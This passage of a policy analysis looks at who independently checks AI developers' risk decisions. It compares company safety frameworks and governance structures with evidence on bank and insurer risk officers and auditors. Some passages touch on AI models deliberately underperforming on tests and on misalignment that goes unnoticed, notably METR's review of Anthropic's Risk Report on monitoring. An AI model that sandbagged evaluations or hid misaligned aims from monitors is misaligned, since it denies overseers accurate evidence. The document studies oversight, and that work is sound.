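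If an insurer refused her the logs, it would breach Article 268, provided that the logs were relevant and necessary to her work. A bank that refused would depart from the EBA Guidelines, but a signatory of the Code could argue that she had received appropriate access. The signatory could not easily say that the material would take too long to collect, because under Measure 10.1 it already keeps detailed descriptions of its tests and tracks key decisions for the AI Office. In all three cases, she should report the refusal to the supervisory board along with her weaker conclusion.

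### Auditors who know enough

An auditor can compare dates, version numbers and meeting minutes without knowing much about machine learning. To interpret a model's raw test answers, she needs someone who can tell whether the model lacked the ability, the question was badly written or the model deliberately underperformed. Most people with this skill work for AI developers, and those in her own company may have built the test or be friends with those who did.

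The company could second a researcher to internal audit for six months. The researcher's knowledge would be up to date, but they would soon return to the research department and might not want to embarrass a future manager. They should come from a team that is not under audit, and the head of audit should assess their work. Even then, they may worry about their reputation among colleagues.

Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before researchers who join internal audit permanently check their own former work, but the researchers' knowledge becomes outdated in the meantime. At one release every 110 days, a researcher who waits a year will be auditing tests of models three releases newer than the ones she knew.

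Outside specialists do not have to return to the research department, but somebody inside the company must be able to judge their advice, so a large developer should also employ a few permanent technical auditors. Gomez and colleagues point out that these companies can attract talented people but may have to learn how to run an audit. A developer could therefore pair a former researcher, who can recognise an evasive technical answer, with an experienced auditor, who knows how to document it so that the research department cannot easily dismiss the finding.

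Such people may be hard to keep. A good researcher may find audit dull, or fear that a few years of criticising colleagues will end her research career. The company would probably have to pay her as much as its researchers, without tying her bonus to the success of their models, and offer her a senior post within audit. If she expects to ask the head of research for a job in two years, she has much the same reason to be lenient as the researcher on secondment.

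## What AI developers have set up

AI developers publish a good deal about who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but very little about who checks those decisions for the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* similarly criticizes the field as a whole for paying more attention to outside evaluations and safety frameworks than to internal assurance.

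Most of the evidence is documents companies have written about themselves. These show what a company has promised. To tell whether it keeps its promises, an outsider needs other evidence, such as a lapse the company has admitted or a review by someone who has seen its confidential material.

### Twelve frameworks scored on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% if it covers it thinly, 50% if it gives reasonable detail but leaves important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Saying that the company "may" do something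 earns a lower score than saying that it will. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median score for governance was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was wider in governance than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers could borrow risk committees and auditors from older industries but have not, whereas some of the methods they need for analysing risk may not exist yet.

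Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, among them OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the researchers could not tell whether this officer makes risk decisions or challenges them.

Scores for external audit were higher. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its framework, and also 90% for a risk committee of senior managers. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses, so its researchers were partly assessing their own organisation's work.

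These scores measure only what the companies' documents say. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA employ internal auditors, as large listed companies do, but scored zero because their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI risk. A company can also score well and then break its commitments. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The criteria test whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company that promised an outside audit could choose a weak auditor without losing marks. The scores also predate the current documents of OpenAI and Anthropic.

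A Future of Life Institute table comparing the 2025 frameworks with the Code's measures shows that the audits Anthropic and OpenAI had in mind concerned security, meaning the protection of models against theft and tampering. An auditor with that remit could tell the board whether a thief might copy the model, but not whether the biological-weapons test in the earlier example was sound.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon and Mistral

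Google, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon have also signed the Code, and the study covered their frameworks. The table shows who checked risk management under the 2025 versions of the frameworks and who received the results.

| Company | Who checks | Who receives the result | Support for independence | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Unnamed governance bodies | None described | Who belongs to these bodies, and whether they also run research |
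| Microsoft | Internal audit, under company-wide procedures | Not specified | The framework calls the audit independent, and staff can report concerns anonymously | Whether the auditors examine AI risk itself or only compliance with procedure |
| xAI | The company, by reviewing its own adherence | Not specified | Staff can report imminent threats to public safety to the authorities | Who reviews, and who oversees the reviewers |
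| Amazon | The team that evaluates the model | The head of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel | None described | Whether the board hears anything |

Microsoft comes closest to what the Code describes, because its framework is the only one of the four that mentions internal audit by name, though only briefly. Microsoft also promises to retest its models at least every six months, in case new techniques have made them more capable. An auditor who examines AI risk as well as procedure would ask whether the testers tried hard enough, in addition to confirming that the tests took place on time.

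Amazon's evaluation team reports any result that exceeds a danger threshold to senior leaders, including the executive in charge of developing the models, who has the most to lose from a delay. If the model in the earlier example were Amazon's, the team would not have to report its result, because the score fell just below the threshold.

Google DeepMind's framework has become vaguer about which internal bodies are responsible. Version 2.0 named three councils that could approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, was also to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well have carried on as before, but outsiders can no longer use the framework to identify the responsible body and ask who sits on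 it.

xAI's framework also became weaker. A version from February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the August version dropped that commitment. It does designate owners for particular risks, who are also responsible for reducing them, but the Future of Life Institute found no body that oversees these owners and no mention of internal or external audit.

Mistral had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, although it had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It may have an unpublished one. Signatories give their Frameworks to the AI Office, which may therefore hold documents from Mistral and others that the public cannot see.

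### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the Framework that it maintains under the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under a California AI transparency law. The full version may name people whom the summary leaves out.

The summary names no internal assurer. The nearest equivalent is a promise of "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to make sure that the people who manage risk follow the framework. OpenAI's lawyers do not build models, so they meet the simplest test of separation. But the legal function also oversees changes to the framework and decides which are needed to keep it adequate. If the lawyers then review the company's risk management, they will be judging it against a document they helped shape. The summary has no rules on who appoints these reviewers, who can dismiss them or what technical help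 they receive.

OpenAI also promises to complete the Code's yearly Framework assessment, but the summary does not specify who carries it out or commit OpenAI to showing the results to a board. Only material updates to the framework have to go to a board. If the assessors discovered that the research team ran its tests after the company had announced a launch, OpenAI could correct the problem without changing the framework, and neither of the two boards that oversee it would necessarily learn of the breach.

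One of these is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that legally provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The summary does not name them or require any to be independent of the rest of the group. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and OpenAI's central leadership makes the final decisions on releases. An assurer who reported only to the Irish board would satisfy the Code's wording but might not reach anyone who could stop a launch.

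The other is the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of the group, which works through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in 2024, a few months after the board briefly removed the company's chief executive. Under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in use, the committee can demand reports from the company's leadership and review and reverse its decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored this arrangement at 90%, tied with Naver's for the highest board oversight score in the study.

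The committee has more power than most supervisory boards, but under the framework its only source of information is the leadership it oversees. It can request any report, provided it knows what to ask for. An internal auditor with her own access to test logs would be a natural addition, and the committee could reverse decisions in response to her findings.

OpenAI's second line is better documented. A Safety Advisory Group of staff from different departments reviews the evidence on each major model and recommends safeguards. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the group decided that the version designed for longer reasoning had reached the "High" danger threshold, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before release. This account comes from OpenAI's own system card, a report published with the model, but it is at least evidence that the group operates. The group's weakness is that OpenAI's leadership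 can reject its advice or decide without it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Californian law and "other regulatory requirements", and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of good practice. According to the announcement, the new framework covers risk assessment, capability tiers, safeguards, the protection of model weights and incident response. The announcement does not mention internal assurance. The AI Office would probably look first at the compliance framework, so a gap in the voluntary policy is not in itself evidence that Anthropic falls short of the Code. But the voluntary policy explains in more detail who decides what.

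Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board.

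Sending directors the criticisms is a safeguard because it shows them where staff disagreed. But two executives judge whether risk management is adequate, a question that Measure 8.1 expects an assurer to answer for the board. Approval from the board and the Trust is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the same risk anyway.

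The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees how the company carries it out, approves decisions on developing and releasing models, and receives reports of breaches. Most of these are duties of someone who owns or manages risk. Under the three lines model, he is mainly in the first line, with some second-line work, so he could not also give independent assurance.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Schuett gives chief science officer and chief technology officer as examples of executives with ultimate first-line responsibility. A founder's wealth also depends on the company's success, which depends on releasing models. The banking rules would bar a chief scientist who directs research from heading risk management. Under the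 Code, Anthropic could still rely on the safe harbour if another executive, with no responsibility for risky core business, monitored systemic risk. The voluntary policy does not name such an executive.

A founder can be a powerful risk owner because he understands the models, colleagues are unlikely to ignore him, and he has more authority than a newly hired risk officer to enforce a delay to a release. That is a good reason to give him the post, but the board still needs someone else to tell it how well he does the job.

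The policy includes several checks on the officer:

- Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one of the people who receive reports is an executive who does not answer to him. If a report concerns his own conduct, a board member is among the recipients.
- The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those that turn out to be unfounded.
- At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, so many people are in a position to notice a misleading claim.
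- Anthropic regularly reviews how it carries out the policy, and roughly once a year pays a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures.

Employees who read a report can object to it, but nobody has assigned them to test its claims or given them time to do so. The policy does not specify who conducts the internal review or who receives it. The outside check expressly covers procedure, not results. An outside reviewer could therefore confirm that the experts wrote a report, colleagues commented and the chief executive signed it, without considering whether its conclusion was right.

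An internal review has produced public results at least once. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several departures from the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, and leaving these out can make a dangerous model look safe.

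Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, and the disclosure is better evidence that somebody was checking than any promise would be. But Anthropic itself also judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but a company that found its own rule inconvenient would be expected to do the same. An independent assurer could have told the board which explanation was more convincing.

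Anthropic's judgements have since become harder to check. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research now required more subjective assessments than it would like. A subjective assessment depends heavily on who makes it, more so than a test with a clear pass mark.

A separate compliance department might eventually take on some of this work. In an undated job advertisement, Anthropic sought someone to set compliance policy and to design and run a programme for testing compliance controls, reporting to the Head of Integrity & Compliance. The advertisement does not mention AI risk. The post is a second-line job because its holder would both draft policies and test the controls that support them, and would report to an executive.

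### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' vote

If Anthropic appointed an independent assurer, the assurer could report to the company's board or, unusually, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the Trust's members as financially disinterested experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust helps choose the company's directors and receives the Risk Reports and regular briefings about them. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer.

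Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made the division of power more formal. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share, held through the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this vote. The vote lapses only once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

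This arrangement could help an assurer, since the executives she criticised would not have chosen most of the directors. In an ordinary founder-controlled company, the founders could replace a board that listened to her. However, Kaplan and McCandlish, the people who have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, are among the seven founders, who share control of most shareholder votes. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, and its value to an assurer would depend on who has to agree to an amendment.

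The Trust also has limited ways to get information. Its briefings come from the company, and the policy gives it no staff of its own to examine test results. Its right to call for an outside review partly makes up for this, but it would still need a reason to suspect that a particular report was wrong. An internal auditor who could contact the trustees directly might provide one.

The listing brings separate checks on the company's finances. US law requires a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, and requires its management to assess the controls over financial reporting. Internal auditors hired for this purpose would examine how Anthropic records its revenue. They could do that work well without reading a Risk Report, so an internal audit function at a listed AI developer is not by itself evidence of assurance over systemic risk.

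### METR's review of a Risk Report

The best public test of a developer's self-assessment is METR's review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That part covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude's review may catch errors, but it has almost no independence because the assessment is about Anthropic's models.

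METR published its findings on 20 October 2026 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But METR's main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

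A board that received only the conclusion would not know whether the risk is low because of good safeguards or because of the model's limited ability. Directors can reasonably expect safeguards to keep the risk low for the next model as long as the safeguards work, but limited ability protects less with each more capable model, so directors relying on it should be asking what will replace it.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Although METR agreed with the result, it was criticizing the process, which is what an internal assurer would examine. A correct result does not show that the process works.

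METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. To Anthropic's credit, it showed this damaging material to a critic who was going to publish.

Anthropic's policy now has fairly strict rules for external reviewers, and these are its most detailed rules on independence. Reviewers need relevant expertise and may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the work, and their superiors, may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers can publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. This is a clear improvement, since all twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic has written nothing comparable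 for the employees who conduct its internal review.

An outside review cannot fully replace internal assurance. METR's review covered one section of one report and appeared about two months after that report. Under its policy, Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, so the directors may discuss it before any reviewer replies. Anthropic says it may later require the outside review to come first. An internal auditor could already be at work while the experts are writing, and could follow up the weaknesses in monitoring between reports.

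Outside review is also not yet guaranteed. The policy requires it when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace at which AI improves.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements that Anthropic made about this threshold in November. On 9 November, the company said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, it said in an amendment to its prospectus that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be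 true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

However, the difference could determine whether outside review is required. Anthropic could argue that the requirement applies only to individual models, and that none of them has crossed the threshold yet. That argument would fit poorly with another part of the policy, which lists outside review of Risk Reports among the company's plans for when the threshold is met. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review. If it doesn't, the question would probably fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include interpreting the policy and whose own decisions the reviewers would examine.

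## Whether formal independence has worked in banks and insurers

Banks have had chief risk officers, board risk committees and independent auditors long enough for researchers to study their effects, and the findings are mixed. US banks with stronger risk functions lost less in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. But when a US law later required other banks to adopt some of the same arrangements, researchers found no fall in risk that they could attribute to those arrangements. Studies also suggest that internal auditors are not always franker when they report to the board.

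Most of the statistical evidence comes from the United States. It tests some of the ideas behind the EBA Guidelines and Solvency II, such as whether risk officers are more effective when they report to the board, but none of it tests either set of rules directly.

### Risk functions and losses at 72 US banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the risk functions of 72 listed US bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks) for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together the companies held 78% of US banking assets. The score combines six facts, mostly from public filings. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: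 whether any independent member has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

They compared the score with tail risk, measured as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the sample. When a company's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. For a company with average tail risk, this would mean an average fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. Companies with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008.

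The score measures a risk officer's standing more than his independence. None of its six facts shows whom he reports to, who can dismiss him or whether his bonus depends on trading profits. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive probably has influence, but also has a lot to lose by annoying the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli also had to estimate the pay of most risk officers, because US companies disclose it only for their five best-paid executives.

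### Cautious banks and powerful risk officers

A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. Its bank will then lose less in a crisis, even if the risk officer never changes a decision. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel, because the bank's general attitude to risk determines both its risk function and its losses.

The bias could also run the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire good risk managers. Strong risk functions would then be more common at riskier banks, and a simple comparison between banks would understate how much good those functions do.

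To find out which pattern was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks responded to the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, and did not improve them any faster. If banks chose risk functions to suit their risks, those banks should have strengthened theirs after a bad experience, so the result fits the business model channel better. It also means that the banks with the most to learn from a crisis may be especially unlikely to reform voluntarily.

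Ellul and Yerramilli tried two ways to separate the effect of the risk function from that of the bank's culture. First, they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of any culture that stays constant. The association with lower tail risk remained, and this comparison produced the larger figure of 13.2%. But it can't remove the influence of a culture that changes, for example when a new chief executive cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

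Ellul and Yerramilli's second approach predicted the strength of a bank's risk function from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The other banks' decisions should not reflect this bank's own appetite for risk, so a link between the predicted strength and tail risk is more likely to be causal, and they found such a link. However, banks of similar size share regulators and markets, which could have affected their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in appetite cannot explain the whole association. A later review by Ellul, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), still lists the direction of cause and effect as a problem for this research.

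In a newer European study, Qureshi and Lamarque (2022) examined banks directly supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) from 2013 to 2017, using governance data collected by hand from annual reports and similar documents. They found that banks with powerful chief risk officers had lower credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. This result is more relevant to the EU rules because most of the period came after the CRD introduced its protections for heads of risk. It suggests that risk officers' power still varied between banks under broadly the same law. But a cautious bank may again have chosen both a powerful officer and safer borrowers.

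### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested the effect of the reporting line itself. They measured US banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, and their return on equity. They had information on reporting lines for 85 mostly large banks, whose shares lost 26% on average.

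The main analysis compared banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks in neither group, adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics. Returns were about 24 percentage points better where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points worse where the officer reported to the chief executive. Having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference.

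However, only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could produce much of the result. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for many other characteristics, but that does not help much with groups this small. They also say they had no valid way to correct statistically for characteristics they could not observe, so cautious banks may have chosen both the board reporting line and safer assets. The study supports the rule on direct access, but 13 banks are too few to show how much the rule helps.

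They also found that, after accounting for the number of meetings, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, while each additional meeting was associated with better ones. In their main analysis, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did as well as one without a committee, but the average was about four. Frequent meetings may help directors understand the risks, or boards that already care about risk may hold more meetings.

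Banks with more independent boards did no better in the financial crisis, and in some versions of the analysis they did worse. Directors who are independent of the chief executive can still want the bank to take more risk. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholders' returns and had accepted risks that looked profitable at the time.

### Risk committees and risk officers required by law

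A law that forces banks to change offers a better test, because it doesn't only affect banks that were already cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, used these thresholds to compare the change in risk at banks that adopted the arrangements with the change at banks that did not. They also compared banks just above a threshold with banks just below it, which should be very similar apart from the legal requirement. They found no evidence that either the committee or the risk officer affected risk.

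An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found that risk fell sharply after the law passed. There was no effect near the thresholds, so the cause was probably something that affected banks on both sides, such as other parts of the law or memories of the crisis. A researcher who looked only at banks with new committees might have credited the committees with the fall.

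There is less evidence on risk officers than on committees. In a summary of their article, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) explain that they could not run the threshold comparison for risk officers because too few banks had between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets. They could run it for committees, but the result applies mainly to banks with assets near $10 billion. A bank of that size may have had simple risks that its full board already understood, and a committee might do more at a bank a hundred times larger.

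*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) separates banks that set up a risk committee voluntarily from those that did so because of Dodd-Frank. Risk did not fall at the banks that were legally required to set one up. The voluntary adopters had lower risk on some measures, especially when committee members had expertise in risk management. Their tail risk was lower, but their share prices were more volatile.

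The difference may arise because a committee works only when the directors want one, or because the voluntary adopters were safer for other reasons. Stulz and colleagues also point out that lower risk is an imperfect test of a committee. A board that trusts its risk figures may reasonably decide that the bank can take more risk, so a useful committee need not make the bank safer. The public bears part of the cost when a large bank fails, so it may see less benefit in such a committee than shareholders do.

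Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees. The chairs said their committees questioned management and relied on direct contact with senior risk staff, but that tasks required by regulators took up much of the time they would otherwise have spent on monitoring. Chairs are unlikely to call their own committees rubber stamps, so their general account of the committees' value is weak evidence. The complaint about time is more convincing because it is specific, although bankers have an obvious interest in criticising regulation. It suggests that detailed rules could weaken the oversight they are meant to strengthen, because a committee that gives its supervisor complete paperwork may have less time to ask why a trading desk's profits have suddenly jumped.

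### Auditors who soften their findings

Schuett lists capture by senior management among the main limits of internal audit. A formal reporting line to the board is supposed to prevent this. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested that assumption in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors judged the risk of fraud while reporting either to management or to the board's audit committee.

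The auditors who reported to the committee gave lower risk ratings. They perceived more threats to themselves when they reported a high risk to the committee than to management, and Norman and colleagues conclude that this fear lowered their ratings. The fear is understandable, because a warning to the committee exposes a manager who could otherwise have corrected the problem before the directors heard of it, and the auditor still has to work with the manager afterwards.

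This study is the most direct evidence against relying on a reporting line alone, but auditors in an experiment know that a mistake will not lead to fraud and that they will not lose their jobs for answering correctly. The study also does not show that the higher ratings were more accurate. It is better evidence for combining access with protection than for sending audit reports back to management, where an executive could ignore them.

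Roussy (2013), in *Internal auditors' roles*, interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. They saw their role as protecting the top manager and helping the organisation perform better, rather than being watchdogs. They described shielding the manager and keeping secrets, and they put the manager's interests before the audit committee's. Roussy calls their understanding of independence "grey independence" because they had adapted the idea to fit a role that conflicts with it.

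These auditors did not need a threat to make them protect the top manager. They thought that protecting him was their job, so a rule that secures their posts would not change their minds. A survey about dismissals would miss this problem. However, Quebec's civil service is very different from a commercial bank, and 42 interviews cannot show how common this attitude is elsewhere.

Direct access also lets the chief auditor choose what impression to give the audit committee. Roussy and Rodrigue (2018) interviewed chief audit executives and other experienced auditors about how chiefs manage impressions in their annual account to the committee. A committee that meets its chief auditor alone avoids management's editing, but it still has to notice any editing by the auditor.

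Sometimes the pressure on auditors is open. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). Of those who replied, 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. The survey covered many industries, and auditors with a bad experience may have been more likely to take part. Auditors told to drop or change a finding may also have refused. Even so, such orders appear to be fairly common, and an auditor can receive one without coming close to dismissal.

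### HBOS and the dismissal of Paul Moore

Case histories show how a safeguard can fail inside a company, which statistics rarely do. But nobody commissions an inquiry when an auditor saves a bank, so case histories cannot show how often safeguards fail.

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank about its sales culture and rapid growth, and that his replacement was a sales manager with no background in risk management. The bank settled his claim for unfair dismissal. In 2008 it came close to collapse, and Lloyds TSB took it over with the help of public money.

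HBOS denied that it had removed Moore for his warnings. It had commissioned an investigation from KPMG, which rejected his allegations, but KPMG was also the bank's external auditor and so had a commercial relationship with it. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised the bank on grounds that did not depend on this dispute. In *"An accident waiting to happen"* (2013), it concluded that the group risk function had low status and lacked independence and expertise because of the way senior management had designed it.

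No EU rule at the time required the supervisory function to approve such a dismissal. The CRD introduced that requirement for heads of risk management in 2013, and CRD VI later extended it to heads of compliance, a role closer to Moore's. A vote would have made the non-executive directors responsible for the decision, but they might well have sided with a successful chief executive.

Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS. His concerns were largely about how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while its largest losses came from lending to companies. His case is good evidence that a chief executive could remove an inconvenient head of a control function, but much weaker evidence that the removal caused the bank's failure.

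### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

A bank can also leave its chief risk officer post vacant. Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. It failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

US rules required a bank of this size to have a chief risk officer, so the gap was in practice, not in the law. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, the bank's figures showed that it had exceeded its interest-rate risk limits, and managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. The change made the risk look smaller without reducing it. A chief risk officer should ask why a model was changed just after its results showed a breach.

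The bank had bought many of the bonds before the vacancy began, so the vacancy did not create the problem. Supervisors had also found weaknesses in the board, the wider risk programme and internal audit, so one good appointment might not have been enough. The case does show a gap in rules on dismissal, which protect the person in the post but do not stop an executive from getting much the same result by leaving the post empty. A time limit for appointing a successor, with a named deputy in the meantime, would address this gap more directly than stronger protection from removal.

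### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had risk managers who could see the danger posed by Archegos, an American investment firm that had made large bets on a few shares. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos could not pay what it owed on those bets. The bank had earned less than $20 million in revenue from Archegos the year before.

A July 2021 report by the law firm Paul, Weiss, written for a special committee of Credit Suisse's board, found that Archegos had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits by wide margins. Risk staff asked the business to reduce the exposure or collect more collateral, but accepted repeated delays. A committee that reviewed the client in early March allowed more time, and Archegos collapsed later that month. The investigators found no fraud. They blamed a culture in which people were unwilling to have difficult conversations or take serious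 problems to their superiors.

Separation was also weak in the first line, where the head of the business's own risk team had previously managed the bank's relationship with Archegos. He was therefore checking a client he had once been responsible for keeping happy. The independent risk department had no such history, but it did not press the matter hard enough either.

Credit Suisse was mainly subject to Swiss rules, which already called for independent risk control. A formal right to object would have added little, because staff could already object and did, though only mildly. Automatic consequences would probably have helped more. If any breach above a set size had gone to the board's risk committee after ten days unless the client had paid, risk staff would not have needed the courage to escalate it themselves.

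### Equitable Life's chief executive and actuary

The British life insurer Equitable Life is the best-documented insurance case of someone checking his own work. From 1991 to 1997, Roy Ranson was both its chief executive and its appointed actuary, the person UK law then relied on to monitor a life insurer's financial health. He was therefore responsible both for paying attractive bonuses to policyholders and for advising the board on whether the company could afford them.

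Lord Penrose's official inquiry into Equitable Life, which reported in 2004, found that the company had paid out more than its assets justified and had not prepared properly for guarantees it had given on pensions. The non-executive directors depended on actuarial advice that they did not understand well enough to challenge. The company closed to new customers after losing a court case about the guarantees in 2000.

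The rules of the time discouraged the double role but did not forbid it. In 2008 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the government department responsible for insurance had committed maladministration by allowing it. Solvency II's general rule on the objectivity of key functions would now give a supervisor a clear basis for objecting. However, the company had given many of the guarantees before Ranson took on both jobs. A separate actuary might also have shared his optimism, although the board would have had a second person to consult.

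### What supervisors have found

Case histories focus on famous failures, but supervisors see many other firms, so their findings partly correct for this bias. EIOPA's 2018 peer review examined how national authorities supervised key functions under Solvency II. It found that insurers commonly gave one person more than one function, most often risk management together with actuarial work or compliance. EIOPA wanted national authorities to examine such combinations more closely, particularly those involving internal audit. An exception meant for firms where separation would cost too much therefore depends heavily on the local supervisor's willingness to question its use.

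The ECB's *Guide on governance and risk culture* (2025) reflects a similar experience with large banks. ECB supervisors still find control functions short of staff or influence at banks that have had all the required posts for years. The guide covers the standing and resources of control functions and their access to the management body, as well as behaviour, including whether people can speak up and whether directors challenge executives.

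These findings show that compliance on paper does not fully protect banks, but not how much worse off banks would be without it. Supervisors also usually look where they already suspect a problem, and they publish their findings in terms too general for outsiders to check bank by bank.

### The evidence for each safeguard

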